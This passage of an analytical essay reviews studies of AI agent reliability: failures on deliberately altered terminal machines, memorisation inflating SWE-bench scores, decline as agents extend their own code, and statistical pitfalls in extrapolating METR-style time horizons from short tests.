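In one task, the agent has to pack two log files, app.log and error.log, into an archive with no folder names in front of the file names. It must then list the archive's contents, extract error.log and record its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. The standard archiving tool is tar. On the altered machine, a background setting called TAR_OPTIONS makes tar put "raw/" in front of every name it stores.

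Singh and colleagues describe two runs of this task by GPT-5.4-mini. In both, the agent created the archive with the usual command, which stored the files as raw/app.log and raw/error.log. When it tried to extract error.log, tar returned an error that the archive contained no such file. The agent also saw the unexpected raw/ prefix when it listed the contents.

In one run, the agent suspected an inherited setting, switched TAR_OPTIONS off, rebuilt the archive and checked the names. It passed all four tests. In the other, it noticed that the names were wrong but repeated the same command, saw the prefix again and stopped. It failed three of the four tests.

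The run went wrong when the archive was created, but the error message didn't appear until extraction. Recording only the point where a run visibly breaks down would therefore place the failure too late.

Some changes produce no error message. In another task, the agent has to count the lines containing "ERROR", "WARNING" and "INFO" in a set of logs. The altered machine stores the logs in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 noticed that the zero counts were suspicious, repeated the search and reported zeros anyway. In another run, the weaker GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and got the right counts.

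### How far success fell

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs from three sets of terminal tasks, with five attempts at each version and at most 32 turns per attempt. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on ordinary and altered tasks:

| Model | Endless Terminals: ordinary | Altered | TB-Lite: ordinary | Altered | Terminal-Bench 2: ordinary | Altered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
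| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 93.2 | 71.7 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 83.6 | 58.3 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 70.2 | 49.3 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 52.7 | 17.6 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 48.3 | 16.6 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 32.4 | 10.3 | 21.1 | 6.9 |
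| Average | 84.1 | 53.4 | 63.6 | 37.6 | 56.2 | 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks in every set. The gap in percentage points can make weak models look better than they are, because a success rate that is already low can't fall by many points. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral Large 3 fell by 14.3 points and GPT-5.5 by 9.1, but this was two-thirds of Mistral's success rate on the unaltered tasks and only a tenth of GPT-5.5's.

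Some rankings reversed on the altered tasks. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on the ordinary Endless Terminals tasks but trailed both by more than 12 points on the altered versions. The choice of task pairs may have exaggerated this gap, because Singh and colleagues sorted candidates partly by how much each change had hurt GPT-5.4-mini in earlier runs and drew from the pairs with small, medium and large drops. This concern doesn't apply to the other reversal, in which GPT-OSS-120B beat Grok 4.20 by 6.7 points on ordinary tasks and lost to it by 6.1 on altered ones.

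More reasoning helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on altered Endless Terminals tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and narrowed the gap between original and altered tasks from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi K2.6 did best at medium effort, and its success on altered tasks was about four points lower at high effort.

### How much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity

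The runs were short, so lost memory is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Added difficulty is a more plausible alternative explanation, because an altered task usually requires all the work of the ordinary one plus a way around the obstacle.

To estimate the effect of difficulty, Singh and colleagues added a third version of the Endless Terminals tasks, in which the instructions state what has changed but not what to do about it. The share of the gap that this information recovers is

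(success when told − success when not told) / (success on ordinary tasks − success when not told)

When agents knew about the change, the gap shrank by an average of 71.7% across models, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%. The remaining 28.3% is a rough estimate of how much harder the altered tasks are to carry out.

The other 71.7% comes from having to discover the change, but not all of that is due to unfamiliarity. Finding a hidden fault takes skill on any machine, and a human administrator would also do better if told where to look. The study didn't have people attempt both versions, so it can't show how much of the gap is specific to language models.

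The pipeline kept only changes that broke a working solution, so the results measure how often agents fail once such a change occurs. The size of the gap therefore doesn't predict how often they will fail in ordinary use. The attacks on KataGo similarly measured its play in positions that rarely arise. GPT-5.5 rated the changes for realism and gave 72% of them at least four out of five for plausibility. Each altered task contained one planted change, but an unfamiliar real machine could differ in several ways at once.

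Using GPT-5.5 to select the tasks lowers its score because the changes target habits seen in its trajectories, but also raises it because the pipeline discarded every change that GPT-5.5 failed to overcome in eight attempts. The other models seem to share many of its habits. In each task set, at least 90% of every model's runs on altered tasks used the changed component, and few successful runs avoided it.

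### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

To find out where agents fail, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each turn of the runs on altered Endless Terminals tasks. An agent "recognised" a change if it treated some output as unexpected, and "diagnosed" it if it identified the cause well enough to guide a response. It "revised" its strategy only if a new approach removed or bypassed the obstacle.

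| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models noticed that something was wrong equally often, so noticing can't explain the difference between them. Grok's biggest drop came between noticing the problem and finding its cause. The last row partly measures success, since a sensible new approach that failed did not count.

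Grok also repeated a failed approach in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one such retry, Grok's next step was another retry 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. This looks like self-conditioning, but agents may retry more when an obstacle is harder for them.

Similar weaknesses appear in tasks that change while the agent is working, such as buying the cheapest flight while prices change. In *STT-Arena*, Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared successful and failed runs of such tasks. The failing agents often kept acting on outdated information or misread the reason for an error. Others made a correction but never checked whether it had completed the task.

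Agents can also see something useful and fail to use it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put a file containing the complete solution in the agent's working folder. On Terminal-Bench, the file appeared in the agent's output in 79–81% of runs, but agents opened or ran it in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the help text described a command that returned the full solution. Agents saw this text in over 90% of runs but used the command in fewer than 7%.

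Engländer and colleagues had another model read the reasoning of two models that had seen a solution and not used it, and it found no case where they suspected a trap. In most of these runs, the reasoning never mentioned the solution. But when the prompt told GPT-OSS-120B to run the solution file, it did so in 95% of runs, and its success rate rose from 56% to 82%.

This supports the distinction between seeing evidence and acting on it. It is weaker evidence about broken expectations, because an agent can ignore a solution file and still finish the task in the normal way, which it cannot do if it ignores a misnamed archive.

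### Search routines carried over from training

The failures described so far could come from poor troubleshooting in general, but a study of household searches gives more direct evidence that agents repeat what they learned in training. In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that had learned from expert demonstrations, as in behaviour cloning. The test houses had layouts similar to those in training, but the objects were in different places. In 84.5% of searches, the agent visited rooms in a sequence it had learned in training.

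Repeating a sequence is not necessarily a mistake, since it makes sense in most houses to look for a mug in the kitchen first. But in ALFWorld, agents trained this way succeeded in 79.3% of tasks in settings seen during training and 71.6% in new ones.

To address this, Bae and colleagues have a language model estimate how likely the object is to be in each place, update the estimates after every look, and choose the next place to check by how much that should reduce uncertainty. This raised the success rate in new settings to 85.3%.

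A further comparison suggests that failing to update was not the whole problem. An agent that searched according to its initial guesses succeeded 82.8% of the time. An agent that updated its guesses and always checked the most likely place needed fewer steps but succeeded 82.4% of the time. Success rose to 87.4% only when the agent also considered what information it would gain from checking each place.

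### Training on altered machines

If routines come from training, different training might make them more flexible. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes the actions from its better attempts more likely.

They compared three collections of 8,000 tasks. One contained only ordinary tasks. In the "unpaired" mix, half the tasks were altered versions of tasks that the model did not see in their ordinary form. The "paired" mix contained both versions of the same 4,000 tasks. A second method, ECHO, used only ordinary tasks but also trained the model to predict the terminal's output. The results on Endless Terminals tasks outside the training set were:

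| Training of Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | Altered | Gap in points | Altered as a share of ordinary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, unpaired mix | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, paired mix | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |

Success on altered tasks was about a fifth of success on ordinary tasks both before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. Both rates rose, which widened the gap between them from 29.2 to 45.8 points, but the wider gap does not mean that the training made the model more fragile.

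Replacing half the ordinary tasks with altered ones raised success on altered tasks from 11.1% to 27.6%, with almost no loss on ordinary tasks. The paired mix had a slightly larger gap between ordinary and altered tasks than the unpaired mix but did better on both kinds of task, so the model with the smallest gap is not always the best.

The same pipeline made the training and test tasks, so the benefits may be fairly specific to the kinds of change used in training. On altered TB-Lite tasks, which came from a different source, the success rate was 2.7% with ordinary training and only 5.0% with the paired mix.

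ECHO did almost as well as the unpaired mix on altered tasks, although it never trained on any. This suggests that learning to predict what a command will do helps an agent when a machine behaves unexpectedly. Chen, Zhu and colleagues found something similar with even smaller models in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025). They estimated how familiar an environment was from how well the model predicted the text describing it.

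In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle unfamiliar to the model, ordinary reinforcement learning raised one model's success rate on a single attempt from 16.3% to 25.6%. But its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts fell from 47.3% to 34.0%, which suggests that it had settled on fewer ways of solving the puzzle. Both measures rose in two environments that were more familiar to the model. When Chen and colleagues trained the model to describe the puzzle's current state and predict the next one before reinforcement learning, it succeeded on a single attempt 59.8% of the time and at least once in eight attempts 69.5% of the time.

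Singh and colleagues also tried to teach diagnosis directly by having the model label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Training with these labels on the paired mix raised success on altered tasks to 37.9%. They then added a reward for trying new fixes after a step labelled as diagnosis or revision. The model used those two labels soon after a failure 88.2% of the time, up from 31.5%, but it did not get better at finding the cause, and its success on altered tasks fell to 25.1%.

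### Changes that arrive midway

In Singh and colleagues' tasks, the machine is already altered when the agent starts, so the adaptation gap does not show whether agents cope worse with a surprise late in a run. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with coding agents in *SWE-Shift*. They paused each agent partway through a task, saved its history and files, and resumed it twice from that point, once with no change and once with a change such as a colleague's edit or a revised goal. Both runs had the same history up to the pause, so earlier mistakes and a long context cannot explain the difference between them.

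All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, fell from 67.35% to 24.79%. The changed condition was also stricter, because the agent had to satisfy the new requirements and preserve other people's work. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 39 original tests, but the run counted as a failure because it had removed a function that a colleague had just added.

Huang and colleagues introduced each change at nine points, from early to late. For their main score, they counted a case as a success if the agent succeeded both with and without the change, or finished before the change arrived. This score was 20.05 percentage points lower for GPT-6 Astra and 15.43 lower for Claude Fable 5.1 when the change came at the last three points rather than the first three. It was slightly higher for some weaker models, including GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K2.6, whose overall scores were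 below 8%.

The strongest systems therefore handled late changes worse. One possible reason is that late changes are harder for anyone because they affect more finished work. Agents may also stop checking their surroundings. In a grid game from *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), conditions shifted every 25 steps, but the agents did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps. Scanning used energy in the game, so cutting back may have been partly sensible.

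An agent can also inherit a machine on which the work looks finished but isn't. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started agents from the files and software left by another agent that had declared the task complete but failed the hidden tests. The new agent received only the original request. Across five models, success on Terminal-Bench was 20.6 to 34.9 points lower than with a clean start on the same tasks.

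On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the drop was between 20.6 and 53.5 points. In most of the failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. One agent inspected the inherited changes, ran the available tests and submitted the work without editing a file. That work failed 11 hidden tests that the agent could pass from a clean start. The flawed work on the machine was enough to mislead the agents. Self-conditioning cannot explain these failures, because the agents' contexts contained no record of the earlier attempt.

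## Coding agents on remembered repositories and growing programs

A terminal agent relies on a machine behaving as machines usually do. An agent that repairs well-known software may rely on details of that particular software. Its training data can include the project, the bug and the developers' eventual fix, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Separately, agents can get worse as a single job goes on, even in a program that nobody has seen before.

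### How old bug reports become test tasks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known test of coding agents. Its tasks come from 12 public Python projects, including the web framework Django. According to Epoch AI, its builders collected accepted code changes and the bug reports behind them, keeping only changes that also modified the project's tests. The agent receives the bug report and the code as it stood before the change, but not the tests. The repaired code must pass both the tests that the old code failed and those it already passed.

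In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks and kept 500 clear ones as SWE-bench Verified. Companies routinely quoted scores on this set when they released new models. Since the reports and repairs are public, a model may have trained on both.

### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

To fix a bug, an agent first has to find it. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, took away everything an agent would normally use for this. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the project's name and the bug report, and asked which file needed changing. An answer was correct if it matched any file in the real repair. The two best models, o3 and Claude 4 Opus, both from spring 2025, scored as follows:

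| Source of the bug reports | o3 | Claude 4 Opus | o3, reports without file paths or imports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 73% | 70% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 71% | 63% |
| Newer reports, same projects | 59% | 56% | 50% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 56% | 47% |

(The abstract gives 53% as the highest score on other projects, but the paper's chart shows the slightly higher figures used here.)

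Liang and colleagues infer that models remember particular tasks and also have an advantage on SWE-bench's 12 projects in general. The claim that they remember particular tasks has better support. On newer reports from the same projects, o3 scored 17 points lower than on SWE-bench Verified, even though general knowledge of the projects should have helped with the newer bugs too. On other projects, o3 scored only four points lower still, and Claude 4 Opus did no worse than on the newer reports.

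Even the 17 points may not all come from memory. Engineers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, and a vaguer description makes the file harder to guess. The researchers also didn't test people who know these projects well, some of whom could presumably name many of the files.

### From finding the bug to repairing it

An agent that remembers which file to change can skip the search, but it still has to write the repair. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models remember more than the location. Human experts gradually revealed each Verified task to a model and checked whether it gave correct details that the prompt had not yet contained. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks. The share on which it recalled the actual code change or the tests was much smaller, though still above 18%.

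Liang and colleagues also tested whether models remembered code. They deleted the functions that the real repair had changed and asked models to write them again from the bug report and the rest of the file. On Verified tasks, 34.9% of the five-token sequences that Claude 4 Opus wrote matched the real code. The figure was 18.2% for newer bug reports from the same projects and 13.9% for other projects, so the model probably remembered parts of some repairs.

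Whether an agent passes sometimes depends on a memory of this kind. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a Django task whose hidden tests required a new parameter called "edit_only", although the bug report never explicitly asked for it. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. An equally skilled programmer who had never seen that version would probably have failed the tests.

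OpenAI also had GPT-5 question other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the changed line from a fix. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, although a second model checked for such leaks. OpenAI published these cases as examples and did not report how often each model could recall such details.

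When a test requires a detail that the task never mentions, an agent that remembers the original repair has an advantage that better programming can't make up for. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, which had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

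### The same bugs under unfamiliar names

Chen and colleagues measured how much familiarity contributes to the finished repair by disguising the projects while keeping the bugs. They reworded the reports, renamed files and functions, changed the order of definitions, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what the code did. For example, Django's "QuerySet" could become "LedgerSuite". Software translated between the new names and the real ones, so the agent's commands still worked and the original tests could check its repair.

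| Model | Original projects | Renaming only | Full disguise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

Gemini's figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so its drop of 14.4 points probably overstates the effect on the full set. All four models kept at least 74% of their original success rate.

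Chen and colleagues broke down the behaviour of two models and found that searching, reading and similar exploration to find the bug made up more than 80% of the actions added when the names were changed. In one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same repair both times. GPT-5.4-mini read more than three times as much text per task in the disguised projects. Unfamiliar names can therefore lower reliability indirectly, by making the episode longer.

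Renaming might also make the task harder for anyone, even a newcomer to the code, because "QuerySet" hints at what the code does and "LedgerSuite" is misleading. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 bug reports that appeared after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which supports the view that the disguise mainly removes an advantage from memory. But a loss in the same proportion as on Verified would have left 14 or 15 solved, and chance could easily hide a difference of four or five tasks.

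The model's much lower score on the newer reports doesn't measure memory either, because those tasks may be harder. Tests built to replace Verified have also had problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation to use them. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks, so its score isn't a clean measure of skill.

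### Programs that agents extend themselves

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how coding agents perform as a job goes on, which is hard to judge from a single bug fix. It has 36 handwritten programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages, for a total of 196. The agent starts with an empty folder, writes a program, and then extends its own code at each stage. In one problem, it builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for two more languages, pattern matching, automatic corrections and finally another three languages.

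Each stage begins with a new conversation and only the files carry over, so a late failure can't be due to a long context built up over earlier stages. The agent never sees the tests and doesn't learn whether its earlier stages passed.

The table shows the share of stages each model solved under three standards. The strictest includes the tests from all earlier stages, the middle one only the tests for the new stage, and the loosest only the core behaviour that the instructions describe.

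| Model | All tests | New stage only | Core behaviour only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% |

No model completed every stage of any problem. Across models, the success rate on core behaviour fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last. The success rate on the new stage as a whole fell from about 26% to 7%, as implied by the reported ratios between the two rates (2.5 at the first stage and 5.4 at the last).

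Part of this decline comes from the scoring. If an agent crashes during a problem, all the remaining stages count as failures, which would not happen with a per-step error rate. The pass rate on the wider set of functionality tests fell much less, from 62.7% to 57.7%.

The decline likely comes from the agent's own earlier design and from the difficulty of later stages, where the agent has to fit each new feature into a larger program. Unfamiliarity is not an obvious cause, because the problems are new from the first stage and supporting another programming language in a search tool is a common request.

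### Whether messy code causes the later failures

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline in the code. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. "Erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function a mass of

C × √L

where C is its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, and L is its number of lines. Erosion is the mass of all functions with C above 10 divided by the mass of all functions. For example, a function with C = 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200. If the rest of the program consists of eight functions with C = 5 and 25 lines each, they also have a total mass of 200, and erosion is 50%.

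Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one eight-stage problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to a single function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 as its complexity rose from 13 to 92.

The agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68 and verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 Python projects written mainly by people. Both measures also grew at least five times as fast per step in the agents' programs. That difference is hard to interpret because a step was a whole new stage for the agents, but the interval between two sampled code changes for the human projects.

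Messy code was a poor predictor of failure. The correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next stage was only −0.018. Program length had a stronger correlation with the pass rate, at −0.212, which fits the idea that adding to a bigger program is harder.

Instructions to write cleaner code did not raise success either. They cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages that passed all tests fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. An early design could still cause later failures through flaws that these two measures miss, such as a wrong assumption about how data will arrive. Testing this would require giving an agent well-designed code at a late stage and comparing the results. Orlanski and colleagues did not do this because they wanted agents to build on their own earlier decisions.

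### Starting late stages from clean code

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *SWE-Milestone*. Their test, first published as EvoClaw, reconstructs part of the history of seven public software projects as 98 "milestones", with between nine and 23 per project. Each milestone is a substantial new feature or change. In the continuous condition, an agent works through a project's milestones in turn, building on its own code. In the isolated condition, it starts each milestone from the project's real code, which contains correct versions of all the earlier work.

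Leading models scored above 80% in the isolated condition, but the best model in the continuous condition, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.03%. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% in the isolated condition and 21.1% in the continuous condition.

These scores give partial credit. Let R be the share of a milestone's new tests that the code passes. If the agent gets F new tests to pass and B old tests are broken, then

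P = (F + 1) / (F + B + 1)

and the score is

2PR / (P + R)

The average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,200 old ones. An agent that passes 15 of the 17 new tests and breaks 60 of the old ones (about 1%) has R = 88% and P = 21%, so it scores 34%. If those 60 tests stay broken and the next milestone includes them again, the agent can score at most about 38% on it, even if it adds the next feature perfectly.

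A score can therefore fall even while an agent's work on each new feature stays steady, because earlier mistakes carry forward. This seems to explain much of the decline. The stronger models' cumulative success on new tests grew almost in a straight line over a project, but they kept breaking old features, and the damage accumulated. Few milestones after the earliest ones passed every test. Gemini 3 Pro did best by that standard, fully completing 13.37% of milestones.

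Harder late milestones probably do not explain the decline. The isolated runs used the same milestones, and their cumulative scores grew almost in a straight line, while those in the continuous runs levelled off.

An agent in a continuous run also carries a long history and its own flawed code. The history seems to have helped for a while, because midway through a project agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns than when they started the same milestone fresh. Later they needed more turns, as errors accumulated. SWE-Residual found that flawed files can lower success even without any history, when new agents inherit another agent's failed work.

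In the isolated condition, the agent also goes back to code it may have seen in training, whereas its own version of the project becomes less and less like the public one. Disguising the projects lowered models' scores by 6 to 14 points in the study by Chen and colleagues. The gap here is more than 40 points, so familiarity probably explains only a small part of it, although the two studies use different tasks and scoring.

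### Large jobs that agents do finish

The results still show that agents could do most of a large job in early 2026, since they scored above 80% when they started from clean code. The average milestone changes about 570 lines across 27 files, which could easily take a developer a day or more. The newest models in either study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from that spring. By the end of the year, the strongest agents often finished single software jobs that would take a skilled person at least a day.

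A series of jobs is riskier if nobody fixes the mistakes in between. A developer who reviews and corrects an agent's code after each feature is closer to the isolated condition. Extra running time alone is a poor substitute for that review. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 18.75 hours per project in a harness that let it keep retrying and scored 26.47%, slightly less than the 28.88% it reached in 8.23 hours with OpenAI's own harness.

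### Repetition as a warning sign

Some failing agents can be recognised while they are still running. Deng and colleagues found the worst results among agents that repeatedly edited the same files but seldom ran tests. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured repetition in the text that agents write. They compared the newest text with each earlier sample by dividing the number of distinct words that appear in both by the number that appear in either, then took the highest result.

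In ALFWorld, which tests household tasks rather than programming, failed runs by the small open model Qwen3.5-9B became repetitive early and stayed that way, while successful runs kept producing newer text. The difference appeared later on tasks that the model failed normally but completed with the researchers' method. The failed and successful runs of those tasks were about equally repetitive over the first ten steps and clearly differed only after step 21 of a possible 50.

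The method keeps training the model during the episode. Every five steps, it makes a small, temporary update based on recent text from the run, giving less weight to phrases it has already trained on. Without that reduced weighting, the updates would teach a stuck agent to repeat what isn't working. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, the method raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B from 57.8% to 62.7% and that of Qwen3.5-9B from 35.6% to 38.4%.

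Wang and colleagues don't assume that repetition makes runs fail, and it may instead be a symptom. As with Grok's retries on altered machines, either self-conditioning or a harder task could explain the repetition. Discouraging the model from reusing words did not help. Qwen3.5-9B completed 49.7% of the household tasks with that setting, compared with 50.7% without it and 55.7% with training during the episode.

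## Whether tests of early steps overstate reliability

Long runs are slow and expensive, so a developer may want to test an agent on the first part of a task and estimate how it would do on the rest. The estimate will be too high if the per-step error rate rises later in the episode, and too low if the rate falls.

Take an episode of 100 steps in which a single error ruins the run. Suppose the error rate is 0.5% in each of the first 20 steps and 3% in each of the other 80. If the rate stayed at 0.5%, 61% of full runs would be free of errors, and this is what a test of the first 20 steps predicts. The true share is

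0.995^20 × 0.97^80 = 8%

With the rates reversed, the error rate is 3% for the first 20 steps and 0.5% after that. The same test then predicts that 5% of runs will be free of errors, but the true share is 36%.

Even if the failure rate per step is constant, a short test gives an imprecise forecast. If 90 of 100 runs get through the first 20 steps, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 82.6% to 94.5%. Extrapolating to 100 steps means raising both bounds to the fifth power, which widens the interval to 38% to 75%.

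### How the average can fall while tasks get riskier

The average error rate at each step can mislead about whether errors become more or less likely during a run. Runs on hard tasks fail early, so the later steps come mostly from easy tasks. This survivor selection, the effect in Ord's footnote, can hide even a risk that rises within every hard task.

Suppose half the tasks in a test carry no risk of error, and the other half carry a risk that starts at 10% and rises by half a percentage point per step, reaching 15% at step 11. At step 1, the average error rate is 5%. By step 11, only 27% of the runs on risky tasks are still going, and the average error rate among all remaining runs has fallen to 3.2%.

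Survivor selection can also make a short test greatly understate reliability. If the risky tasks instead have a constant 10% chance of failure at each step, 67% of all runs get through the first ten steps. Extrapolating from that to 100 steps gives a predicted success rate of 2%, but the true rate is 50%, because every run on a safe task succeeds. A developer could run each task several times to identify the two groups, then forecast each group separately.

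### How METR estimates time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how an agent's success changes with the length of a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and its length is the geometric mean of the times they took when they succeeded. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In the form that Zhao uses, the chance of success on a task of length t is

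1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. With h = 5 hours and β = 0.8, for example, the agent would succeed on 78% of one-hour tasks and 22% of 25-hour tasks.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, not by how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions, so METR's curve doesn't give an error rate per step. Agents attempt whole tasks, so the curve doesn't come from sampling early steps either, but its estimates for long tasks can still depend heavily on results from shorter ones.

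This became a problem in 2026, when the best models could do almost everything in METR's set of tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the set had few very long tasks and that METR had often estimated how long those tasks take people instead of measuring it. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

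*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures, citing The Information. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

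METR's update to its time horizon plot added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse when the work required judgment. In one task, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. A long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers is therefore weak evidence of how models will perform on other kinds of work.

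The exact time horizons also depend on estimates of how long humans take to complete the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The rate of progress is more certain, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Results on short tasks can also overstate how well an AI system will do on long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but does rise outside that range. Someone who tested an agent only on tasks of 3, 10 and 30 minutes would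 see similar success rates, and would be too optimistic if they expected the same at five hours.

### Constant, falling and rising hazards in the same data

Ord's 2025 model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. An agent's 80% horizon is then ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 32%, of its 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is five hours, the agent should succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half.

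The later analysis by Hamilton allowed the hazard to change with the length of the task. Its curve can be written as

0.5^((t/h)^κ)

where κ = 1 means a constant hazard and a lower value means a falling one. Hamilton's estimates for leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9, according to Zhao. With κ = 0.7, the two models compare as follows:

| Task length | Success with a constant hazard | Success with κ = 0.7 |
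|---|---:|---:|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 77% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 16% |

Ord noted in 2026 that if the hazard falls during a task, agents do better than the constant-hazard model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. Someone who measured 77% success on tasks a quarter as long as the 50% horizon and assumed a constant hazard would predict 35% success at the horizon and 1.5% at four times that length. On these figures, extrapolating from short tests this way underestimates success on long tasks.

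But the falling curve could come from survivor selection, because some of METR's tasks are much harder for an agent than others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao used the repeated runs to separate these differences between tasks from changes within a task. If the hazard within a task is constant, two independent runs of length t carry the same total risk as one run of length 2t, so the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This holds however much the tasks differ, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

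More generally, suppose the total risk in a task grows in proportion to t^k. Two successes at length t should then be as likely as one success at length

2^(1/k) × t

For a constant hazard, k is 1 and the multiplier is 2. For a rising hazard, k is above 1 and the multiplier is smaller, for example about 1.41 when k = 2.

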